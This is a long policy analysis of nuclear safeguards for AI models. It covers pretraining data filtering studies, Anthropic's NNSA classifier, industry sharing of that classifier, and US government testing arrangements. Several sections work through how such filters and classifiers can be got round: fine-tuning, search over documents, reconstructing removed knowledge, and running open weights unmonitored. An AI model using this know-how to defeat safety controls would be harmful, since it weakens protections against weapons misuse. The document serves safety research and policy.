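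A nuclear version could use DOE's published list of key words for finding Restricted Data as its first stage and a small classifier trained using NNSA's indicators as its second. The second stage would see only the documents that the first one flags, so their catch rates multiply. If the key words catch 99% of concerning documents and the classifier catches 94.8% of those, the filter catches 93.9% overall. The first stage therefore has to flag documents broadly, and it would still miss any that discuss a weapons problem without the usual vocabulary.

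### Ten billion documents

This example assumes a corpus of 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are concerning. It also assumes that a single classifier screens them all, with the 94.8% detection rate from Anthropic's test of conversations and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Anthropic has not published either rate for documents.

concerning documents removed = 0.948 × 100,000 = 94,800

concerning documents left in = 5,200

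benign documents removed = 0.001 × 9,999,900,000 ≈ 10 million

share of removals that are correct = 94,800 ÷ 10,094,700 ≈ 0.9%

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Benign documents removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 49% |

A nuclear filter's false alarms would fall mostly on documents about nuclear subjects, and hardly ever on recipes or football reports. A developer might not mind losing 10 million documents, since they are only 0.1% of the corpus, and O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents and saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But if the corpus had 20 million benign documents on reactors, nuclear medicine, arms control and other nuclear subjects, and all the false alarms fell among them, the filter would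 remove half of them.

For the same reason, the keyword stage may not reduce these losses much. If it passed 5% of the corpus, the classifier would process 500 million documents instead of 10 billion. But most of the 10 million wrongly removed documents probably contain nuclear terms, so they would pass the first stage and the classifier would still remove them.

How much the 5,200 remaining documents matter depends on how often they repeat what the filter removed. Suppose the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 5.2%. A fact that appears in only one document has a 94.8% chance of being removed. If it appears in ten, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.948¹⁰, or about 41%, and with 50 copies it is about 93%. Filtering therefore works best on rare knowledge. This suits nuclear weapons fairly well, because the most widely repeated facts about them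 are also the least secret. Even when a copy survives, a model may need to see the fact more than once to learn it.

### What the filtering experiments found

Chen and colleagues compared six ways to recognize CBRN content. They had no labeled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless ones. Their best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines detection and precision and has a maximum of 1. The small model they used for the full corpus scored 0.94.

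They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on general knowledge, code and prose. This is encouraging about its side effects, but the unfiltered model had so little of the relevant knowledge that the benefit is hard to judge. For comparison, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that one of Amazon's models scored 71% on the chemistry part of the same question set.

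Filtering failed when Chen and colleagues added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second step. The filtered model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than it would have with no filter. They suspected that real pretraining documents differed too much from the invented ones on which this classifier had scored well. Anthropic measured the nuclear classifier's 94.8% detection rate on invented text too, and on conversations rather than documents, so that rate is a poor guide to how well the classifier would filter a corpus.

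*Deep Ignorance* gives stronger evidence that the effects of filtering can last. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The strictest filter used only the blocklist and removed every document containing two or more of its terms. Another filter added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which let some of the harmless science back in.

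The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing the choices. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of texts. The filtered models still resisted this after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, more than ten times what models with other safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the rival methods but taught the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

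The study also shows that such tests can easily mislead. On the public biology questions, a program that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, while the unfiltered model scored only 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, which makes their main results more trustworthy than the raw scores.

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its two gpt-oss models, which it released for anyone to download. It reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and concentrated on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It also cut several biology datasets by about half, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports. OpenAI did not publish how many documents it removed or compare the models with unfiltered versions. Its account therefore shows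 that a large developer finds filtering practical, but not how much the filter achieved.

In 2026 Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of removing whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model could not read them either.

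The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology, the neighboring subject, but not in more distant subjects.

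The same experiments also give reasons for caution. Larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge after token removal took 13 times as much text as restoring it after a leading method of making a finished model forget. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two teams removed different knowledge, compared filtering with different methods and measured success differently, so it isn't clear which result a nuclear filter would come closer to.

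Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered text and, at intervals, also adjusted it to predict medical text worse. In a model with one billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another alternative, in which a developer concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a few parameters during training, removes those parameters before release, and can keep a complete version for trusted users.

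None of these studies reports a test of nuclear knowledge.

| Study | Largest model | Knowledge tested | Nuclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", not specified | Weapons-related questions | None, though the filter covered CBRN |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology related to threats | None |
| OpenAI | 117 billion parameters | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity | None reported, though the filter covered CBRN |
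| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medicine | None |
| Glarou and Jaggi | At least 1 billion parameters | Medicine | None |

Chen and colleagues took their questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has no nuclear section. The label "CBRN" makes this easy to overlook. Amazon, for example, tested its model for CBRN risks with the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. Anthropic's filter may have removed many documents on nuclear weapons, but the published test could not have detected any effect on what the model knew about them.

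Biological data may also be easier to filter than nuclear documents. Developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 were able to leave out viruses that infect certain organisms, or a large set of viral proteins, because scientific databases label each sequence. Nuclear documents have no comparable label to distinguish reactor calculations from weapons calculations.

### The case for filtering open-weight models

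All the safeguards that Anthropic built with NNSA depend on Anthropic running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it themselves, so its developer can't see the conversations. A classifier that flags them helps only if whoever runs the model chooses to install it. Users can also train the model to stop refusing. As OpenAI acknowledges, the developer can't revoke access after release.

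Developers filter pretraining data before they release a model, so filtering still works when the model runs on a computer the developer never sees, or when someone steals the parameters of a closed model such as Claude. An open-weight developer can also filter data without watching its users, which avoids the privacy problem that shaped the partnership between Anthropic and NNSA.

The scarcity of nuclear text may also help. If the 100,000 concerning documents from the earlier example averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 100 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge in their filtered models by training them on about 150 million tokens of biology papers, in two passes, and the attack failed. Someone trying to restore nuclear knowledge might struggle to collect that much relevant text. A state weapons program would have its own documents, but it would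 also have its own experts and so need the model less.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that Claude's training data contained any nuclear secrets, and filtering is a way to keep them out deliberately. It would add little protection for real secrets, because most are not on the public web. It would mainly be useful for removing leaked details and public documents that explain difficult steps unusually well.

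Not every open-weight developer thinks nuclear knowledge deserves the effort. The Apertus team considered an attacker who wants to make a weapon at home, and left nuclear weapons out of its tests because the components are hard to obtain, assemble and deliver. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds that such tests matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. Like Anthropic's similar argument about materials, this argument fits a lone attacker better than a government that already has the materials.

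### Knowledge that a filter can't keep out

The strongest practical objection is that weapons information overlaps with reactor physics. DOE separates open information from Restricted Data mostly by level of detail, but a document filter mostly detects subjects. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested models on the knowledge that reactor operators need, using questions and reference texts drawn entirely from public documents of DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States. A nuclear filter would have to leave such documents in the training data, but a keyword list that includes DOE site names would send many of them to the second stage.

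Rathi and Radford found only a small loss in biology when they removed medicine, which suggests that a good filter can remove one subject without much damage to a neighboring one. Reactor physics and weapons physics may be harder to separate, because both start from the same chain reaction. A developer could preserve the physics they share by removing only the most specific documents, but the model would then keep more of the knowledge it needs to work out what was removed.

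*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points to research in which language models combined scattered pieces of training data into general knowledge that no single piece stated. It lists as unsolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. The *Progressive* affair gives some reason to expect that they can, because a filter that removed Howard Morland's and Chuck Hansen's writings would leave much of the public material they started from.

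Stronger models should be better at this kind of reconstruction, but the experiments provide very little evidence about them. The largest model in a controlled comparison had 6.9 billion parameters, and none of the comparisons tested a model that could reason at length. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse once a model can learn from the few examples the filter misses. They reply that a model that has to reason its way to the missing knowledge would write down many steps, which a monitor could catch. That is a fair point about Claude, but it doesn't help with an open-weight model running on a private computer with no monitor.

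Search tools are another way around a filter. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions along with the abstracts of the papers that contained the answers. The filtered models did well, because they could read and use biology they had never learned. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But when they combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, none of the defenses worked.

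The researchers note that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But for someone who can't understand the document, most of the help comes from having it explained, and a filtered model that still knows reactor physics could probably explain it.

There is also a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, warns that filters can suppress unwanted information as well as dangerous information. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but it is much harder for them to notice that it never learned something, especially if a government agency wrote the list of what to remove and the developer can't publish it. If the developer shares its filtered data, other companies' models may have the same gap without their developers' knowledge. This isn't a decisive argument against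 removing bomb designs, but a secret list used to filter training data needs closer outside scrutiny than one that only flags conversations.

For Claude, filtering pretraining data looks like a modest addition to safeguards that can respond to what a user does. It is also one of the few measures that users of an open-weight model can't switch off. A narrow filter for rare, detailed documents makes the most sense for such a model, because a broad one would damage its knowledge of civilian nuclear topics, and a capable model could still work out what was removed.

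### The pile of removed documents

A filter that removes dangerous documents also collects them in one place. In the example, one document in 100,000 was concerning before filtering, compared with about one in 106 among the removed documents, a concentration roughly 940 times higher. Making the filter more accurate would make the model safer but the collection more dangerous. If half the removals were correct, the collection would shrink to about 200,000 documents and be very useful to someone building a weapon.

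Storing the flagged documents may also create legal problems. Together they could count as a classified compilation, since a filter based on NNSA's indicators would select them with expert guidance. They could also include leaked Restricted Data, which the developer would then be storing on an ordinary commercial system without knowing which documents contained it.

The developer has several reasons to keep the removed documents, even though deleting them would be the obvious solution. Without them, nobody can check the filter's mistakes or restore harmless documents. Glarou and Jaggi's method needs a supply of the unwanted text during training. A developer that wants a complete model for trusted users, as Rathi and Radford suggest, has to train it on the removed material at some point.

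Even deleting the flagged documents would not always stop others from finding them. A list of the removed web addresses would lead to the same documents, and so would a copy of the filter, since anyone could run it on a public crawl of the web. The problem is worst for open-weight developers who also publish their training data. If such a developer started from a public corpus, an outsider could compare the two versions and see what was missing. In the example, about 99% of the missing documents would be false alarms, which would partly hide the dangerous ones.

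O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem by removing harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. EleutherAI explains that this let them be fairly open about their data and results, and they released their models and training data. Developers of a nuclear filter could not be as open, so their results would be harder to check than those of *Deep Ignorance*, which is convincing in large part because of its openness.

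A developer could reduce the risk by having the filter skip documents as the training program loads them, without saving them to a separate file. It could keep only a small random sample of them to check for errors, and deliberately remove some ordinary nuclear documents so that the gap in the training data reveals less. If the developer needs to keep all the removed documents, NNSA is better equipped to store them than a company is, because it already holds far more sensitive material.

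### An experiment with NNSA

Researchers could study part of this question without classified information. They could remove a harmless nuclear engineering specialty, such as the chemistry of reactor cooling water, from the training data and keep the rest of the field, then test whether models of increasing size work out the missing specialty from general physics and chemistry. If even small models did so easily, a filter for weapons knowledge would be unlikely to work. If large models failed, that would support filtering but not prove that it works for weapons, because weapons knowledge may overlap more or less with the remaining data.

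NNSA would have to take part in settling the question. As a first step, the agency could run the filter on a million randomly chosen real documents inside its Top Secret environment. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would flag about 1,000, which a few specialists could read. Only about ten of the million would be concerning, too few to measure detection, so NNSA would add 300 concerning documents that its staff had chosen. If the filter caught 285 of those, the 95% range for its detection rate would run from about 92% to 97%. The agency would share only the totals, to avoid commenting on any particular publication.

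The developer would then train nine models from scratch, three at each of three sizes. At each size, one model would train on the unfiltered corpus, one on a corpus filtered with a list that outsiders had compiled from public literature, and one on a corpus filtered with NNSA's indicators. Ordinary nuclear texts would replace the removed documents so that all the models trained on the same amount of text. Comparing the models trained on the two filtered corpora would show whether NNSA's indicators add anything to what outsiders can work out.

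It would be easy to measure in public how much less useful screening makes the model to civilian users. The tests could include the reactor-operator questions of Hwang and colleagues and *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary nuclear knowledge. The developer should decide beforehand how large a drop in score it would accept, for example two percentage points on each.

NNSA's specialists would measure the benefit of filtering in the Top Secret environment, using versions of the models that don't refuse and without knowing which model they were questioning. They would test each model alone, then with a searchable library of public documents, and finally after fine-tuning on whatever relevant text an outsider could realistically collect. The agency could publish how much less useful each filtered model was than its unfiltered counterpart, rounded to the nearest ten percent, without revealing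 any of the questions.

If a large gap remained in all three tests, open-weight developers would have a good reason to adopt the filter. If the gap disappeared once the models could search, filtering would protect only against people who use a model without consulting other sources, and a serious weapons builder would consult them. The trend across the three sizes would matter most, because even the largest test model would probably be smaller than the models that worry NNSA. If the gap narrowed as the models grew, a filter that worked in the experiment could still fail on a frontier model.

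## Sharing the classifier with other developers

When Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in August 2025, it promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. It hoped any AI developer could use the partnership as a blueprint for working with NNSA. Marina Favaro of Anthropic hoped the classifier would become a voluntary industry standard. A year later, the Forum had not published such a blueprint.

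### The parts Anthropic could share

Anthropic didn't specify what it would share. In its announcement, it promised to share its "approach", then wrote that it was making "these resources" available to other leading companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. A company that received the trained classifier could try it on its own conversations right away, while one that received only a description of the approach would need its own agreement with NNSA before it could build anything.

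Neither partner has published terms for sharing anything with other developers, so the second column of the table is inferred from who made each part.

| Part | Who probably controls it | What a recipient must do | What it would still have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator list | NNSA | Get NNSA's permission and limit who sees the list | Test prompts, classifier, review process |
| Example prompts | NNSA | Get NNSA's permission and limit who sees them | Larger test set, classifier, review process |
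| Test set | Anthropic and NNSA | Keep the prompts private and out of its training data | Classifier, benign prompts typical of its own users, review process |
| Trained classifier | Anthropic, NNSA and the DOE laboratories | Run it on its own conversations and protect it from theft | Threshold for a flag, review process |
| Method | Anthropic | Reach its own agreement with NNSA | Everything above |

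The method is the easiest part to share, because Anthropic has already published an outline of it, but it saves another company the least work. If five more companies followed the same steps, NNSA would have to repeat its year of red-teaming five times. NNSA could avoid much of this work by giving them its existing list of indicators, since these describe weapons development in general and should apply to any model.

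The trained classifier would save other developers the most work, but how easily they could use it depends on how Anthropic built it. If it is a set of instructions for Claude based on the indicator list, the recipient would probably get much of the list too. The recipient would then have to pay a competitor to use Claude, or adapt the instructions to its own model and test them again. If the classifier is a separately trained model, the recipient could copy it, but anyone who broke into any recipient's systems could steal it. Anthropic could also keep the classifier and check conversations that other companies sent it, but those companies would be giving their users' private conversations to a competitor.

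Anthropic's test scores would not necessarily hold for another company's users. The earlier example assumed a million nuclear conversations, 100 of them concerning, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so about 9% of flags were correct. A company that sells mainly to power plants and hospitals might have the same 100 concerning conversations among ten million. The same classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms there, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

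### The Forum's nuclear work

In December 2025, four months after Anthropic's promise, the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) listed four areas of work: biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and companies' safety frameworks. The Forum has since added a nuclear workstream, which aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum's page on the workstream has only one news item, the August 2025 Axios article on Anthropic's classifier.

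The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists eight briefs, reports and research updates from the period between the classifier's announcement and the end of July 2026. Only one, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), is specifically about nuclear risk, and it mostly leaves weapons development aside. The Forum explains that progress on that topic requires nuclear expertise and highly classified information, a problem it can avoid by studying the security of civilian nuclear sites and materials instead. The paper mentions classifiers once, as a way to "flag keywords", and links to Anthropic's post, though Anthropic designed its classifier to do more than that.

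The Forum probably chose its subject independently of the classifier. The subject came out of workshops that the Forum funded and held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, starting in July 2025, a month before Anthropic's announcement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) summarizes these discussions and argues that developers and nuclear experts can make significant progress without discussing the technical details of weapons, because the main obstacle for a terrorist group is getting the nuclear material. The Forum goes further and suggests that strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. If other developers accept this argument, they have a defensible reason not to spend money on a nuclear classifier.

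Anthropic may have kept its promise even though no blueprint is public. The Forum releases nuclear-related information only after expert review, and its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about dangerous capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. Anthropic could have given the other members the details privately. A company that used the classifier might also keep quiet about it to avoid warning the people it was trying to detect.

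Other companies' public descriptions of their safeguards can be too general to show whether they have adopted the classifier. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the section on attempts to get around the model's refusals mentions that OpenAI also runs classifiers, but not what subjects they cover. The fixed set of test prompts in that section concerns biology, violence and cybersecurity. This leaves open whether OpenAI has a nuclear classifier. It is also unconfirmed whether Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have adopted the classifier, but that doesn't mean they turned it down.

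Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The framework contains no secrets, which makes it easier to agree on as a public standard. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the framework, and the Forum invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

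The Forum could write a similar standard for nuclear classifiers without publishing any indicators. For instance, it could set a minimum number of benign test prompts and require companies to report false alarms in the same way. This would fall short of the shared tool that Anthropic's spokesperson described, but outsiders could at least compare different companies' classifiers.

### OpenAI and the Department of Energy

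OpenAI ran into the same secrecy problem as Anthropic. Its *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports that the company tested o1 for nuclear and radiological risks without any classified information or Restricted Data, and acknowledges that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with DOE.

Nine outside experts questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. They initially rated four of their 42 conversations high risk, but additional experts lowered those ratings. In the final ratings, 32 conversations were low risk and ten were medium risk. The finished model refused all the medium-risk and high-risk prompts. It also correctly answered 70% of 87 difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as sabotage and the illicit purchase of radioactive material. OpenAI concluded that, as far as it could test, the finished model could not meaningfully help develop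 such weapons. These results are more informative than anything Anthropic has published about its own nuclear tests, because OpenAI reported the number of experts, the version of the model and the spread of the ratings. But NNSA's specialists could test for knowledge that OpenAI's experts were not allowed to use.

A month later, OpenAI announced an agreement with DOE's national laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the agreement would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three NNSA laboratories share. The agreement would also support the laboratories' work on securing nuclear materials and reducing the risk of nuclear war, with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. OpenAI expected this to lead to broader safety work on chemical, biological,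 radiological and nuclear risks. On 28 August, a week after Anthropic presented its classifier, NNSA (2025) announced that the models were running on Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

By then OpenAI had researchers with security clearances and a model on a classified system used by weapons scientists, which is much of what a test like Anthropic's would need. But the announced purpose was research, and scientists who use a model as a tool don't necessarily check whether the public version would help someone else build a bomb. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), which described the partnership again that December, mentioned evaluations for biology laboratories but no nuclear-risk tests or nuclear classifier. Such tests may have happened in secret, but the public evidence supports only a research partnership.

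### The agreements with CAISI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with a different part of the government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST announced on 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that CAISI would evaluate the three companies' models before release. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments and by evaluators from across government.

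The announcement doesn't mention nuclear testing. NNSA's specialists could take part under these terms, and a classified environment would let them ask questions they could not ask a public model. OpenAI has described its own work with CAISI as covering cyber, chemical and biological risks and "other national security-relevant domains", which could include nuclear weapons. But this doesn't confirm that anyone has tested these companies' models for nuclear risks. Even if someone has, a test before release measures what a model can do, and a company would still need a classifier to find out what its users are asking.

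Confirmation became less likely within days. On 11 May, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the link to the announcement had stopped working and later led to CAISI's general website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff were told to remove the page but not why. CIO Dive found no explanation either. Removing the announcement doesn't cancel the agreements, but in June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings altogether.

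Keeping test results secret was already normal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The classified benchmarking that President Trump ordered in June 2026 won't necessarily fill the gap, because it concerns cyber capabilities.

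### One shared classifier or several

If all developers used one classifier, they would share its cost and apply the same standard, so a person could not look for the most lenient company. However, the classifier's mistakes would affect every developer. That may be worse than having several different classifiers, depending on whether they block answers or only flag conversations.

Suppose someone asks five companies' models the same dangerous question, and each company runs a classifier on every conversation. As in the earlier example, each indicator list covers 80% of dangerous questions and each classifier detects 94.8% of those, so any one classifier misses about 24% of dangerous questions. The table also assumes that errors in separately made lists and classifiers are unrelated.

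| What the five companies use | Chance that at least one answers, if classifiers block | Chance that none notices, if classifiers only flag |
|---|---|---|
| One list and one classifier | 24% | 24% |
| One list and five classifiers | 39% | 20% |
| Five lists and five classifiers | 75% | 0.08% |

If five developers each build their own classifier, a person who tries all five models can get an answer when just one classifier fails, so a shared classifier is better for blocking. Separate classifiers are better for monitoring, which is what Anthropic's classifier seems to do, because the person goes unnoticed only if all five fail. But building five classifiers from NNSA's single list would help very little, because they would all miss the subjects the list leaves out.

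Truly independent lists would be hard to get because only people with access to Restricted Data know which secrets a list should cover, and experts with similar training may overlook the same subjects. For example, Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both of OpenAI's multiple-choice question sets for o1, so a subject he overlooked could be missing from both.

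The benefit of a flag also depends on what the company does with it. If the company bans the person and tells nobody, the person can keep using the model of a company whose classifier missed the question. The Forum's information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses in safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. It isn't clear whether the agreement covers an ordinary user whom one company suspects of seeking a weapon.

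Sharing the list carries its own risk, because any company that receives it could leak it. Assuming each company has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 10% with one company and 45% with six. A leak would also do more harm if all six relied on the list, because someone who learned how to avoid its indicators could do so at every company.

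NNSA could get some of the benefits of a common standard by using a common test instead of sharing the classifier. Each company would build its own classifier from public literature and give NNSA a copy. The agency would run all the classifiers on the same hidden prompts and return only the totals for detection and false alarms. The classifiers could still differ in what they missed, and no company would need to hold the indicator list. However, NNSA would have more work, and a company with a poor score would not learn which subjects to add.

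### Developers outside the arrangement

A shared classifier would do little about open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor conversations on other people's computers. Case Lackner and Kara also warn that some developers may include no adequate safeguards because they want to save time, don't know the risk, or are malicious.

A classifier could still cover people who use an open-weight model through a commercial service. The company that runs the servers can monitor the conversations even if it did not develop the model. A shareable classifier would be most useful to such companies, because they may have no nuclear expertise. But anyone worried about being flagged could run the model on a private computer, so monitoring would mostly catch people who were careless or lacked the hardware.

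Many open-weight developers are Chinese, which makes sharing politically harder. NNSA could hardly give a Chinese company a list of the subjects that US weapons experts consider most revealing, or the trained classifier, from which the company could reconstruct part of that list. A Chinese company would have its own reasons not to submit an unreleased model to a US weapons agency. The Forum doesn't solve this problem. Its board, as listed in the 2025 annual report, had representatives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from xAI or any Chinese company.

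Chinese developers could follow the method without receiving anything from NNSA. China has nuclear weapons, so it has its own experts who could write a separate list for Chinese companies. That list might cover subjects that NNSA's leaves out. It would help with models that the companies run themselves, but like any other developer, they couldn't monitor a model's users once they had published its weights. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that the responsibility for managing these risks will fall disproportionately on the people who protect nuclear sites and materials.

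## What the partnership depends on in government

Anthropic and NNSA work together voluntarily. No federal statute requires AI developers to submit models for nuclear testing or requires NNSA to test them. A presidential memorandum gave NNSA that task for about nineteen months, until President Trump rescinded it in June 2026. Three months earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of Energy (DOE) has not announced how either decision affected the nuclear tests.

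### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. According to Axios, it called for DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Its nuclear provisions were more specific. NNSA had 120 days, until late February 2025, to work toward being able to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, with Restricted Data where necessary. It had 180 days, until late April, to complete first evaluations of at least two frontier models. By late July, and every year after that, DOE was to send the President an assessment summarizing the results.

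The memorandum's instructions bound the government, not the companies. NNSA had to finish evaluating each model within 30 days of receiving it from the developer. NNSA had already been testing Claude for six months when the memorandum was issued, so the memorandum did not create the partnership with Anthropic. It mainly made the work harder to drop than a pilot program with a planned end date, because a yearly report to the President requires new tests. DOE has not published its assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether NNSA met the deadlines or whether its tests of Claude counted toward them.

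According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. He did not revoke NSM-25, which was still in force when Anthropic announced the classifier that August. Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 an outdated document that had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". That complaint is about how agencies use AI and has no obvious bearing on tests for nuclear risk.

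The published text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Of the tasks it gives the Secretary of Energy, the closest to NNSA's tests is forming partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming. But those partnerships are meant to protect American AI systems from theft and copying, whereas NNSA tested whether models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could require testing for nuclear risks. If it doesn't, NNSA may still test models but no longer has a presidential instruction to do so.

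### The order to stop using Claude

The break between Anthropic and the government began over military contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, traces it to January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. The company refused on 26 February.

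Salem, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile headed for the United States in a hypothetical nuclear attack. That argument was about how the military may use Claude, and nobody has reported any disagreement over NNSA's tests.

Trump announced his order on social media on 27 February. Accounts of the deadline differ. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had six months. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reported six months for the entire federal government, and Salem also described a six-month phase-out for agencies. NNSA had to stop immediately if the first account is right, and by late August if the second is.

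DOE used Claude for much more than nuclear testing. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* lists it as available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses", which could therefore have included a Livermore chemist's use of Claude as well as the classified red-teaming.

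A ban on using Claude need not end NNSA's testing of it, since checking a product for dangers is different from relying on it, though NNSA does have to run Claude to test it. The other parts of the partnership depend less on the government, as the table shows. The table's last two columns are inferred from how the partners worked before the order.

| Part of the partnership | Must NNSA run Claude? | If NNSA withdrew |
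|---|---|---|
| Testing new models in a Top Secret environment | Yes | The tests would stop |
| Revising the indicator list | Not necessarily | Anthropic could go on using the old list if NNSA allowed it |
| Checking the classifier's labels | No | Anthropic would have to grade new test prompts alone |
| Monitoring users' conversations | No | Anthropic could continue as before |

A break in the partnership would do little damage at first. The classifier would keep flagging conversations, but nobody with access to nuclear secrets would check whether a newer Claude could give help that the 2025 list didn't anticipate, and that gap would grow with each new model.

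### The courts and DOE's review

The Pentagon went further than other agencies and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label typically used for foreign adversaries, according to O'Brien and Toropin. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In California, a district judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled in its favor in August.

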